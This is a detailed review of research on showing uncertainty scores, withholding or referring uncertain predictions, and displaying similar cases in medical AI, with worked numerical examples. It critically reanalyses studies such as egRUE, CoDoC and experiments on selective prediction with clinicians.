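If a bare number is hard to use, reasons for the doubt might help. Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, propose a method called egRUE that divides an uncertainty estimate among the features of the patient's record or image. It works as follows:

1. A network called an encoder condenses the patient's data into a shorter list of numbers.
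2. A second part of the network predicts the diagnosis from that list.
3. A decoder tries to rebuild the original data from the same list.
4. The program measures how far each rebuilt value is from the real one.
5. It multiplies each error by the feature's influence on the prediction and adds up the results.

uncertainty = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ × |*x*ⱼ − *x̂*ⱼ|

Here *x*ⱼ is the real value of feature *j*, *x̂*ⱼ is the rebuilt value, and the weights *w*ⱼ add up to 1. To find the weights, the program compares the patient with a sample of training patients. A feature gets a high weight if the patient's value is far from theirs and the prediction is sensitive to that feature. The decoder learned from the training data, so it rebuilds values more accurately for patients similar to those in the data. A large error therefore suggests that the model was trained on few patients like this one.

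The next table uses invented values, scaled so that they are comparable.

| Feature | Rebuilding error | Weight | Contribution to uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.480 |
| Age | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.070 |
| Diet score | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| Total | | | 0.595 |

The decoder rebuilt the diet score worst, but this error contributes least to the weighted total because diet hardly affects the prediction. It would have contributed most to an unweighted total.

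In one real case, a lung cancer model wrongly gave a positive result for a 71-year-old man who smoked and drank. The overall uncertainty was 0.916, of which the method attributed 0.48 to smoking, 0.24 to sex and 0.11 to alcohol. An oncologist said that "smoker: yes" was not enough and that they would need to know how much the man smoked. A single percentage for overall uncertainty could not have prompted that question. But the method identified only the feature, and the oncologist had to work out what information was missing. The calculation also does not show that a fuller smoking history would have corrected the prediction.

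The method also mainly measures unfamiliarity. If two diseases look alike and both are common in the training data, the decoder may rebuild the image almost perfectly even though the diagnosis is uncertain. Still, in Wang and colleagues' tests, egRUE ranked wrong predictions as more uncertain than right ones fairly well, with an AUC of 0.84 for lung cancer, 0.81 for colorectal cancer, 0.79 for retinal scans and 0.93 for blood cells. For the two cancers, which the models predicted from records rather than images, plain entropy did almost as well (0.81 for both).

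### Five experts and nine blood cells

Wang and colleagues showed five medical experts nine images of blood cells. The AI was right with low uncertainty on three, wrong with high uncertainty on three, and wrong with low uncertainty on three. The experts first saw the prediction with its uncertainty score and rated how much they agreed. They then saw which parts of the image accounted for the uncertainty and reported whether this changed their confidence in the prediction.

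The experts gave 30 responses to the six wrong predictions and agreed with the AI in 12 of them (40%), even though they could see the uncertainty score. Wang and colleagues conclude that uncertainty estimates alone are not enough to prevent overreliance. This is plausible, but half of the wrong predictions had a *low* uncertainty score, which would have reassured the experts. The paper does not report how many of the 12 agreements were with these low-uncertainty predictions. If all of them were, the experts never agreed with a wrong prediction that was flagged as uncertain, and the problem was the errors that had low scores.

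Adding the reasons tended to raise confidence in correct predictions and lower it in wrong ones with high uncertainty, as it should. For wrong predictions with low uncertainty, the effect was mixed, and in four responses the experts became *more* confident in a wrong answer. In all four, they explained that the highlighted regions matched what they were unsure about themselves, and they took this as a reason to believe the AI. Clinicians most need help with these low-uncertainty errors, because the score doesn't flag them.

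With only five participants, the study can't establish much. Even if the 30 responses were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 40% agreement rate would run from about 25% to 58%. But each expert gave six responses, so one credulous participant could have supplied half of the 12 agreements. The experts also gave no diagnosis before seeing the AI's, so some of the 12 may have been mistakes they would have made anyway. And because everyone saw the reasons second, a change in confidence could come partly from looking at the cell again.

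### Why the results differ

The effect of showing uncertainty depends partly on how informative the score is. In the earlier invented example, the AI gets 20 lesions wrong, and clinicians who see its answer alone diagnose 8 of them (40%) correctly. If a low score raised that rate to 50% by making clinicians careful, and a high score lowered it to 25%, the overall rate would depend on how many of the 20 errors had low scores and how many had high ones.

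| Errors with a low score | Errors with a high score | Correct, answer alone | Correct, with score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| 12 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 12 | 8 | 7 |

If *w* is the gain from a warning and *m* the loss from misplaced reassurance, the score helps with these errors only when more than *m*/(*w* + *m*) of them get a low score. Here that threshold is 15/25, or 60%. An overconfident network gives many of its errors a high score, so the same display can help with one model and do harm with another. The calculation leaves out the AI's correct answers, some of which clinicians will abandon if the score is low.

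How useful a warning is depends on how often the AI errs. Suppose a model is right for 950 of 1,000 patients and flags 200 of its 1,000 predictions as uncertain, including 35 of its 50 errors. A clinician who rechecks all 200 will find the AI right 165 times, and may stop checking. Errors were far more common in the experiments. Six of the nine predictions in Wang and colleagues' study were wrong, and Duan and colleagues deliberately chose a third of their cases because the outlines were poor. Warnings would probably seem less useful in ordinary practice than in these experiments.

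The effect of expertise varied between studies. The spinal maps raised trust by 0.9 points among residents and by 0.4 among the most senior physicians, but there were only three people at each level. In the melanoma study, clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy gained slightly more accuracy from the explanations, while those who rarely used it did best with the diagnosis alone. Beginners may be unable to act on a warning, because rejecting the AI's answer helps only if they can find a better one. Experts can find one, but Agarwal and colleagues' results suggest that uncertain predictions can also do more harm to confident readers, by leading them to abandon a correct judgement.

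It is still unclear whether high confidence scores mislead clinicians more than low scores help them catch errors. In the breast study, low scores clearly changed behaviour and high scores did not, but the significant fall in accuracy occurred with high scores. In the radiology experiment, the harm occurred when the AI was uncertain, and the melanoma labels made little difference either way. Experiments on skin cancer in 2020 and chest X-rays in 2024 also showed clinicians probabilities or confidence scores, alongside other kinds of help. To settle the question, researchers would have to count how many wrong AI answers clinicians override when they see a high score, a low score or no score.

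## Hiding or referring uncertain predictions

A doctor who sees a score of 0.55 has to interpret it, and the experiments with displayed scores provide little evidence that clinicians do this well. The system can act on the score instead. In abstention, also called selective prediction, it gives no answer when the score is too low and leaves the decision to the clinician. For the man with the spot, the screen would show no diagnosis.

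A hospital could use abstention in two ways. It could have doctors diagnose every patient and hide the less reliable predictions from them. Or it could let the AI diagnose the patients with high scores by itself and refer the rest to doctors. Referral saves more of the doctors' time, but nobody checks the AI's confident errors.

### 1,000 lesions in order of score

Usually, the developer chooses a threshold α, and the system answers only when its confidence score is above α. Raising α lowers the share of cases answered, which engineers call "coverage". This is different from the coverage of a prediction set.

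Suppose an AI misdiagnoses 160 of 1,000 lesions. The developer sorts the lesions by score into five groups of 200. From the highest-scoring group to the lowest, the AI makes 4, 10, 20, 44 and 82 errors. Abstaining on one group after another, starting with the lowest scores, gives these results.

| Share answered | Lesions answered | Errors among them | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 160 | 16.0% |
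| 80% | 800 | 78 | 9.8% |
| 60% | 600 | 34 | 5.7% |
| 40% | 400 | 14 | 3.5% |
| 20% | 200 | 4 | 2.0% |

The risk-coverage curve plots the error rate against the share of lesions the AI answers, and developers also use it to measure discrimination. Here the error rate falls steeply as the AI answers fewer lesions, and is lowest when it answers almost none. That low rate is misleading because it leaves out the referred lesions, which someone still has to diagnose.

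### Retinal photographs in 2017

Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, measured how well a network detected diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, after they removed the images with the most uncertain predictions. They estimated uncertainty by Monte Carlo dropout and tested the network on 53,576 retinal photographs. For detecting any retinopathy, the AUC rose from 0.889 on all the images to 0.898, 0.908 and 0.918 with 10%, 20% and 30% removed. On a separate collection of 1,200 images, it rose from 0.936 to 0.968 with 30% removed.

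Removing the most uncertain 20% of images raised accuracy on the rest to about 90%, compared with about 87% when 20% were removed at random. These figures imply about 130 errors per 1,000 images, with 80 among the 800 retained images and 50 among the 200 referred. The referred images therefore included fewer than half of the errors, and the network had classified about three-quarters of them correctly.

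The choice of uncertainty measure mattered. When Leibig and colleagues used the ordinary softmax output to measure uncertainty in detecting mild or worse retinopathy, referring up to about 30% of the images gave worse results than referring the same number at random.

Many of the referred images were clinically ambiguous. At one threshold, nearly 20% of them came from patients with one healthy and one diseased eye, compared with about 8% of the images the network kept. The uncertainty measure was less reliable for unfamiliar input. The network's uncertainty about everyday photographs overlapped with its uncertainty about retinal images, so it could diagnose an everyday photograph instead of referring it.

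British screening standards require a sensitivity (the share of diseased patients the test finds) of at least 85% and a specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) of at least 80%. An older recommendation set these minimums at 80% and 95%. On the larger collection, the networks had to refer between 0% and 30% of the images to meet these standards, depending on the task, the network and the standard. The results cover only the images the networks kept. A screening programme also has to diagnose the referred patients, and its accuracy on them depends on the doctors.

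### Hard for the AI, hard for the doctor

Doctors probably do worse on referred cases than on others, because a blurred photograph or an unusual lesion is difficult for them too. A simple estimate would not account for this difference.

Suppose doctors working alone would also misdiagnose 160 of the 1,000 lesions, with 16, 20, 26, 38 and 60 errors in the same five groups. The next table sums the AI's errors on the lesions it answers and the doctors' errors on the rest. The last column shows the total a developer would predict by assuming doctors make 32 errors in every group.

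| Share the AI answers | AI's errors | Doctors' errors | Total | Predicted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 160 | 0 | 160 | 160 |
| 80% | 78 | 60 | 138 | 110 |
| 60% | 34 | 98 | 132 | 98 |
| 40% | 14 | 124 | 138 | 110 |
| 20% | 4 | 144 | 148 | 132 |
| 0% | 0 | 160 | 160 | 160 |

Errors are lowest when the AI answers for 60% of the lesions and refers the other 40% to the doctors. This leaves 28 fewer errors than either the AI or the doctors would make alone, while the developer would have predicted 62 fewer. Referring more than 40% makes the results worse, because the doctors make 26 errors in the middle group and the AI makes 20.

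In 2024, Konuk, Welch and colleagues, in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, proposed measuring this total directly:

joint error(τ) = AI's errors(τ) + doctors' errors(τ)

Here τ is the share of patients for whom the AI gives an answer, and both terms are fractions of all patients. They applied it to ultrasound scans of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients in eight countries. Each patient had scan assessments from about 14 of the 66 participating doctors and a diagnosis established by tissue examination. As the AI became less certain, both its error rate and the doctors' rose, but the AI's rose more, so the doctors were more accurate below a certain level of certainty. A 2025 study of brain tumour surgery, *Enhancing decision-making in glioblastoma surgery through an explainable human-AI collaboration*, likewise reports that the AI's least confident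 wrong predictions were about as difficult for the human rater as for the AI.

Referral still helped with the ovarian tumours, where every combined system did better than the doctors or the AI alone. On scans from unfamiliar ultrasound machines, the F1 score was about 4% higher than for either alone, and the doctors had to read only a quarter of the cases. As in the invented example, referring too many cases made the results worse.

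A hospital would struggle to find the best threshold in advance. On scans from familiar sources, one method worked best when the AI answered 60% of cases and another when it answered 95%. More scans had to be referred when they came from unfamiliar hospitals and machines, and Konuk and colleagues warn that a threshold chosen on the original data may not suit such scans. Their results are probably optimistic, because for each type of network they reported whichever uncertainty measure gave the lowest joint error at any threshold.

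Good discrimination did not guarantee a good combined system either. On familiar data, the network that best ranked its own errors (AUC 0.798) had the lowest combined score of the seven, by a small margin. It was also the least accurate classifier.

### Learning when to refer

A threshold rule takes no account of how well clinicians would do. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, describe a Google system called CoDoC that learns this from past cases. It works as follows:

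1. Collect cases that have an AI score, a clinician's decision and a confirmed diagnosis.
2. Estimate for each possible score whether the AI or the clinicians are more likely to be right, with a chosen weighting of missed disease against false alarms.
3. Smooth the estimates across neighbouring scores, because a few unusual cases could otherwise distort them.
4. For a new patient, use the AI's answer if the estimate favours it. Otherwise, send the patient to clinicians, who work without the AI.

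If clinicians do even worse than the AI on cases with a particular uncertain score, CoDoC can leave those cases with the AI. It needs only the AI's score, so it works with commercial products that a hospital can't modify. But this also means that it either refers all patients with the same score to a clinician or leaves them all with the AI, even if a doctor would find some of those cases easy.

The main test used mammograms from 25,856 UK women, 414 of whom had biopsy-confirmed breast cancer within 39 months. In the UK, two readers examine each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements.

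| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Two readers, with a third if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set for fewer false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |

With the first setting, CoDoC would have spared about 200 women a false alarm. The abstract reports a 66% reduction in the clinicians' workload and a 25% reduction in false positives, although the specificities in the table imply that false positives fell by about 21%.

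The second setting would have found about 14 more cancers than the readers did, but it would also have raised about 250 more false alarms. Dvijotham and colleagues describe its specificity as "non-inferior" because their test allowed a loss of up to five percentage points, which is a lot in a programme where most women are healthy.

On chest X-rays for tuberculosis, CoDoC reduced false positives by 5% to 15% with three of five commercial AI systems. For the other two, the researchers showed that no rule based on the AI's score could have produced a significant improvement.

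All these results are retrospective. The researchers combined the AI's answers with decisions that clinicians had already made in ordinary practice, and Google DeepMind (2023) calls the settings "hypothetical". A radiologist who received only the referred mammograms might decide differently, either because she would see a different mix of patients or because she would know that the AI had referred each one.

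### "The model defers to you"

Simulated gains from hiding predictions depend on the similar assumption that clinicians who know the AI has withheld a prediction decide as they would without AI. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption in a preregistered experiment, meaning that the researchers recorded their plan in advance. Sarah Jabbour also led the University of Michigan experiment with heat maps.

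The 259 participants were doctors, physician assistants and nurse practitioners from nine US states, nearly all of whom practised hospital medicine. They read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including the chest X-ray and laboratory results. For each patient, they judged whether each of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause, then chose treatments. A patient could have any combination of the three, or none.

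The AI made 135 predictions for 45 patients and was right 75% of the time. The researchers picked out 28 predictions with an average accuracy of 10%. The other 107 averaged 91%. Each participant saw three patients without AI and then six with it. A random half of the participants saw every prediction. For the others, the message "the model defers to you" replaced the 28 predictions, while the remaining predictions for the same patients stayed on the screen.

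The table shows how clinicians did on the diagnoses affected by the 28 predictions.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 64% | 53% | 58% |
| False diagnoses, when the disease was absent | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Missed diagnoses, when it was present | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Showing participants the wrong predictions lowered their diagnostic accuracy on those cases by ten percentage points. Hiding the predictions reduced the drop to two points, which was not statistically significant. On the 107 better predictions, accuracy rose from 80% without AI to 85% with every prediction shown and 86% with the wrong ones hidden. Weighted by the size of the two sets, overall accuracy was about 77% without AI, 79% with every prediction shown and 81% with the wrong ones hidden.

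But the clinicians' errors had changed. When the system hid its predictions, they missed 18% more diagnoses and 35% more treatments than they did with no AI. These increases are relative, so the 18% is the rise from 39% to 46% in the table. Only the increase in missed treatments was statistically significant. A patient whose heart failure goes untreated may be worse off than one who gets an unnecessary drug, and overall accuracy doesn't measure that difference.

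Participants always saw the patients without AI first, which weakens the comparison with no AI because tiredness or haste could explain some of the later omissions. The comparison between hidden and displayed predictions is stronger because Jabbour and colleagues assigned participants to those groups at random. Participants were also answering an online survey, and clinicians responsible for a real patient might take more care.

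### How silence becomes "no disease"

The on-screen message did not indicate whether the patient had the disease. Before continuing, participants in that group had to choose the correct explanation of the message, which was that the patient "may or may not" have the condition. They may still have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the disease, even though it was present in about half of the hidden cases.

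Jabbour and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that doctors focused on the predictions still on the screen. Suppose a patient has both COPD and pneumonia. The system shows a score of 85 out of 100 for COPD and 20 for heart failure, but defers on pneumonia. The doctor can now attribute the patient's breathlessness to COPD, so she may not look for a second cause. A system that makes only one prediction per patient would not have this problem, and withholding the AI's answer did reduce the harm from its errors in an earlier experiment by Bondi and colleagues, in which people looked for animals in wildlife photographs.

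Their third suggestion is that the message made cases seem harder and led clinicians to think more slowly and analytically, which some research links to more diagnostic errors. Participants rated the cases as slightly harder (1.27 on a four-point scale, versus 1.17 without AI). But slower, more analytical thinking would not obviously make clinicians miss more diseases while making fewer false diagnoses. The other two explanations fit that pattern better because in both, clinicians come to see the hidden disease as less likely. The experiment can't distinguish between those two. A hospital could try a more explicit message, such as "pneumonia not assessed, please check", but this study tested only one wording.

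### What a real score would hide

The researchers chose the 28 predictions knowing the right answers, so about 90% of the hidden predictions were wrong. With a real uncertainty measure, that share would be much lower. The network was wrong on only about a quarter of the retinal photographs it referred.

The experiment's results give a rough estimate of how well a measure must pick out wrong predictions. Hiding a wrong prediction raised clinicians' accuracy by eight points, from 56% to 64%. Hiding a right one would presumably lower it by the five points they gained from seeing it. Hiding predictions therefore improves overall accuracy only if more than 5/(5 + 8), or about 38%, of the hidden ones are wrong. If only a quarter were wrong, hiding 100 predictions would prevent about two errors and cause nearly four. The threshold would differ for other tasks and clinicians, but a hospital can estimate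 it for its own. It would also need to count missed diseases separately, since hiding correct warnings of pneumonia could lead clinicians to miss more cases.

### Who loses the predictions?

Abstention could also affect groups of patients unequally. If a model is less reliable for older patients, a system might hide most of its predictions for them, and their doctors would lose whatever help the AI gives. But if the hidden predictions were mostly wrong, older patients would benefit most from abstention.

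Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, studied this with emergency department records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville and a hospital in Boston. One model predicted at triage whether a patient would die or need intensive care, and another predicted at discharge whether the patient would return within 30 days. A separate auditor program predicted which of the models' outputs were likely to be wrong or highly uncertain, and hid them.

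The researchers took clinicians' original decisions from the records and used rules to simulate how they would respond to the AI, so no clinicians took part. The simulated clinician always accepted a prediction for patients who were elderly, took several medicines, had at least five chronic conditions or had a severe complaint, and accepted it 20% of the time for everyone else. The simulated assessment changed only if the AI predicted a worse outcome than the clinician had. The table shows the AUC of the resulting decisions.

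| | Clinicians alone | AI alone | All predictions shown | Best auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Nashville | 0.772 | 0.868 | 0.796 | 0.784 |
| Triage, Boston | 0.804 | 0.881 | 0.837 | 0.811 |
| Discharge, Nashville | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.914 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.927 | 0.829 | 0.821 | 0.917 |

Hiding some of the AI's predictions reduced its benefit where it was better than the clinicians. It prevented most or all of the harm where the AI was worse, but the result beat the clinicians working alone only in Nashville. A hospital whose model is worse than its doctors might do better not to use it.

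To measure fairness, Brown and colleagues compared error rates between groups:

gap = ½ × |difference in sensitivity| + ½ × |difference in false positive rate|

For example, if clinicians using the AI identify 80% of the younger patients who deteriorate and 70% of the older ones, with false positive rates of 20% and 16%, the gap is the average of the 10-point and 4-point differences, or 7 points. A smaller gap counts as fairer. With these models, hiding predictions was often fairer than showing them all. When the AI was better than the clinicians, it was at least as fair as leaving the clinicians without AI. When the clinicians were better, they were either fairer than at least one version of the auditor or not significantly different. The auditor that looked for uncertainty was the fairest of the three in four of eight experiments, half of which used an artificial model that was right 95%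 of the time.

These results are somewhat reassuring, but the measure could miss a serious disparity because the researchers added together the gaps for race, age and gender. A wider gap between racial groups could be offset by a narrower one between age groups. The measure also doesn't show whether the auditor hid predictions more often for one group than for another.

The simulation also assumes that a clinician keeps her original decision when the auditor hides a prediction, which is the assumption Jabbour and colleagues tested. The simulated clinician never became less worried about a patient because of the AI. The simulation therefore could not reproduce the missed diagnoses seen in the experiment, or show whether they would affect one group more than another.

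Brown and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how clinicians interpret a missing prediction. They also warn that clinicians who know the system hides uncertain predictions may trust the remaining ones more. If the patient population then changes and nobody updates the auditor, it could let wrong predictions through to clinicians who have stopped checking them.

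## What clinicians do when shown similar cases

A system that shows similar past cases alongside its answer gives the doctor something to check that answer against, whereas one that withholds an uncertain prediction leaves her to decide without it. Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, argue that such comparisons encourage clinicians to verify an AI's answer before they accept it, which heat maps do not allow. If they are right, clinicians who see the answer with similar cases should catch more of the AI's errors than clinicians who see the answer alone. That is more likely when retrieval isn't restricted to cases with the AI's predicted label, since those cases can't contradict its answer.

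### 302 raters and seven diagnoses

*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and Kittler, 2020) reports an experiment with 302 raters from 41 countries. More than half were board-certified dermatologists, and most of the others were dermatology residents or general practitioners. The raters chose one of seven diagnoses for each image, first alone and then with one of four displays. One display showed similar images with known diagnoses, retrieved with the same network that made the predictions. The retrieval appears to have been unrestricted, since raters had to infer a diagnosis from the resemblances.

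| Display | Effect on accuracy | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|
| No support | | 5.6 seconds |
| AI's probability for each diagnosis | rose from 63.6% to 77.0% | 4.6 seconds |
| AI's probability that the lesion is malignant | no improvement | 5.2 seconds |
| Similar images | no improvement | 16.5 seconds |
| Share of earlier human raters who chose each diagnosis | improved | 4.5 seconds |

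Raters took about 12 seconds longer per lesion with similar images than with the seven probabilities, or about 20 minutes longer per 100 lesions. They also lost interest in the images, enlarging few of the thumbnails at first and fewer as they went on.

The result is disappointing because, in the 2018 dermatoscopy study, a simple vote among retrieved images performed about as well as the network's own output.

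However, the comparison put the similar images at a disadvantage. Only the two displays that ranked the seven diagnoses raised accuracy; the other two left the ranking to the rater. Someone who copied the AI's top diagnosis would have been right about 80% of the time on the network's public test set, whereas the similar images offered no answer to copy. The experiment therefore shows that similar images are a poor substitute for probabilities, but it doesn't show what they add when a doctor sees both. The main results also don't separate the lesions the network got right from those it got wrong. Tschandl and colleagues accept that another form of retrieval might still help, and point to the refinement tools that pathologists tried in 2019.

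The researchers tested the effect of AI errors directly, but only for the probabilities. Whenever the network favoured the correct diagnosis, they switched the numbers so that a random wrong diagnosis had the highest probability. Among 155 raters, the real predictions led to a median gain of 9.5 percentage points, and the false ones to a median loss of 6.3 points. Raters at every level of experience, including experts, were susceptible.

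This experiment tests overreliance more cleanly than most, because the researchers turned right answers into wrong ones, so the images were not unusually hard. Real errors may mislead people more, since a network is likely to confuse diseases that look alike, and a random wrong diagnosis should be easier to spot. Raters could not detect the errors from the scores either, because the wrong diagnosis now had the top score. They tended to switch to the network's choice when the network gave it a much higher probability than their own diagnosis. The researchers did not test misleading similar images, so the experiment does not show whether those would have done as much harm.

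### Searching without an AI answer

Choe et al. and Röhrich et al. also used retrieval as a search aid in their reader studies of lung disease on CT. A radiologist with a puzzling scan can use such a tool like an atlas, to see what similar scans turned out to show. The search doesn't rely on a predicted diagnosis, so the results aren't restricted to one, and there is no AI answer that could be right or wrong.

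Retrieved scans can still mislead readers if most of them show a disease the patient doesn't have. A search that returns mostly such scans is the nearest equivalent of an AI error, so a reader study should report accuracy separately for those searches. They may be common for some diseases, since the earlier test of chest-scan retrieval found much better matches for interstitial lung diseases than for other lung diseases. If readers become more accurate on interstitial diseases but less accurate on the others, their average accuracy could still look good.

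### One typical X-ray

The other experiments were all label-restricted, because they showed an AI diagnosis with images of the same diagnosis. In a 2024 experiment, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. Some physicians saw boxes around the regions that supposedly led to the diagnosis. The others saw a prototype, a single typical X-ray of the predicted disease, beside the patient's own. Three radiologists prepared both kinds of explanation, so no program searched for the prototypes. Each physician received correct advice on six cases and wrong advice on two.

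| Physicians' accuracy | Marked regions | Prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Advice correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Advice wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The researchers randomly chose which of a physician's cases came with wrong advice, so case difficulty doesn't explain the fall in accuracy. Accuracy was 69 points lower with wrong advice than with correct advice among physicians who saw marked regions, and 59 points lower among those who saw a prototype. So the prototype weakened the influence of the advice, and physicians who saw one also spent longer considering the advice.

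Most of the weakening came from physicians failing to use correct advice. When the advice was wrong, physicians were 2.5 points more accurate with the prototype, but that difference could easily be due to chance, partly because each physician saw only two such cases. Even if the difference is real, physicians were 7.5 points less accurate with the prototype when the advice was correct, so prototypes would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than three-quarters of the time.

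The study also compared two explanations without including a group that saw the advice alone, and the physicians did not record a diagnosis before the advice appeared. The results therefore cannot show whether a prototype is better than the AI's answer alone, or how much the wrong advice reduced accuracy compared with having no AI.

### A confidence score drawn at random

Each piece of advice in this experiment came with a confidence score, which the researchers had drawn at random from the whole numbers between 65% and 94%. A wrong diagnosis was as likely to get 93% as a right one, so the scores could not have helped clinicians catch errors.

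The average score was 79.5% and the advice was right 75% of the time, so the scores were only 4.5 points too high overall. But by design, their AUC for detecting errors was 0.5, no better than chance. A physician who rejected all advice with a score below 80% would, on average, have discarded half of the correct diagnoses and kept half of the wrong ones.

The researchers found no clear effect of the scores on physicians' own confidence or on how useful they found the advice. This is weak evidence about real confidence scores, because these scores were random and physicians could learn nothing from them. The scores also determined which images physicians saw, with textbook examples of the predicted disease for high scores and subtler examples for low ones. Some wrong diagnoses must therefore have come with both a high score and a textbook example.

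### Four confirmed examples

Solomon and colleagues tested several examples instead of one. They call their method 2-factor retrieval because the AI has to retrieve the right images and the clinician has to connect them with the X-ray in front of her. She sees the AI's diagnosis with four X-rays in which other physicians have confirmed that disease. The researchers describe choosing these images by their label and leave the selection of more similar ones to future work, so the four X-rays were examples of the disease but not necessarily the closest matches to the patient's X-ray.

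The 69 participants included 25 radiologists, and the others worked in fields such as emergency medicine and surgery. Each diagnosed 12 chest X-rays from a list of 14 options, three with each of four displays. The researchers picked the X-rays so that the AI was right on two-thirds of them. The last column below combines the published figures in that proportion.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All cases |
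|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% | 38% |
| AI's answer alone | 64% | 27% | 52% |
| AI's answer and heat map | 65% | 25% | 52% |
| AI's answer and four examples | 69% | 27% | 55% |

The paper reports the highest "overall accuracy (70%)" with the four examples, but that figure, listed as 0.69 in its table, covers only cases the AI got right. Accuracy on all cases was about 55%, three percentage points higher than with the AI's answer alone.

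Even the five-point advantage on cases where the AI was right is uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from 57% to 81% with the examples and from 51% to 76% without them. Solomon and colleagues also report that the effect of the AI being right did not differ significantly between displays.

When the AI was wrong, clinicians were right 27% of the time both with and without the examples. Verification should have helped in these cases, and there is no sign that it did. But each clinician saw an average of only one wrong AI answer per display, so each percentage is based on about 69 answers. The study could have missed a modest benefit or harm.

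The paper draws two conclusions from the cases the AI got wrong, and they are hard to reconcile. It infers from physicians' low accuracy that they trust the AI too much, and from their similar accuracy without AI that they fall back on their own expertise. The first inference fails because clinicians working without AI were already 21 points less accurate on these X-rays, which means the images were harder.

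The second inference isn't secure either. Clinicians' accuracy was 24%, which left limited room for it to fall, and accuracy doesn't show whether they copied the AI. A physician who would have chosen one wrong disease alone but switched to the AI's wrong disease counts as wrong both times. Solomon and colleagues list agreement with the AI as a further measure, but the paper doesn't report how often clinicians adopted the AI's wrong answers, which would have shown whether they copied it.

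They also highlight answers that clinicians gave with low confidence. About 30% of these were right when clinicians saw the four examples, compared with 15% when they saw only the AI's answer and 10% when they saw a heat map. But the clinicians rated their confidence after seeing the display, so the display may have changed which answers were in the low-confidence group. For instance, if the examples made clinicians less sure of some correct answers, the group's accuracy would rise even if no one diagnosed better.

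### Lay people with three similar lesions

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, combined an AI answer with an actual search for similar images. They first tested 623 people without medical training, who had a short lesson on the warning signs of melanoma and then tried to tell melanomas from naevi in 12 photographs. The AI was right on ten of the 12. One group saw its prediction with a confidence score. The other groups saw a heat map, three similar images, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that could process images.

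The program retrieved only images with the predicted label, choosing the two closest with the patient's skin tone and the closest with a contrasting tone. The written explanations also supported only the prediction, because the researchers instructed GPT-4V to justify it whether or not it was correct.

The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when people saw the AI. The last column is calculated from the two before it and gives the AI accuracy below which each display would do more harm than good.

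| Display | All images | AI right | AI wrong | Break-even AI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence score | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 | 63% |
| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 | 62% |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 | 61% |
| Written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 | 61% |

The displays rank in the same order in the first three columns. Displays that helped people more when the AI was right also harmed them more when it was wrong, as we would expect if the displays differed mainly in how persuasive they were. Seeing similar images did not make people better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

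Compared with a prediction and confidence score, similar images added 2.3 points to the accuracy clinicians gained when the AI was right and 2.4 points to the accuracy they lost when it was wrong. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the two displays may have had the same effect. If the differences are real, similar images would give better overall accuracy with any AI that is right more than about 51% of the time. That would favour them in most products, but clinicians would make more mistakes on the patients the AI gets wrong.

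Overall accuracy also hides the fact that the AI mainly stopped people from mistaking harmless moles (naevi) for cancer. Averaged over the four displays, it raised accuracy on naevi by 11.1 points and on melanomas by only 0.5, which was not significant.

A revised version of the study appeared in *Nature Medicine* on 4 August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, reports a gain of about 13% and a loss of about 21% for the written explanations. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), a trade report on the article, puts these at 13.4% and 21.1%, and reports a loss of 14.6% for the prediction alone. These figures match the preprint. Neither report gives figures for similar images,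 so the 10.9 and 17.0 in the table come from the preprint alone.

### Physicians with little to lose

The second part of the study tested 153 primary care physicians on a much harder task. For each case, they saw one photograph, without the patient's history, and typed in up to three diagnoses in order of likelihood. Most of the images showed one of four diseases that doctors diagnose less accurately on dark skin, such as Lyme disease, and the rest came from 30 other common conditions. The AI was right on about 79% of the images.

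Without AI, the physicians put the right diagnosis first 11.5% of the time. The AI raised this by 25.8 percentage points with a prediction and confidence score, 21.6 with a heat map, 21.0 with similar images and 17.7 with a written explanation. The gains from the four displays did not differ significantly. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, MIT News) reports that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone, but this is true only of the averages.

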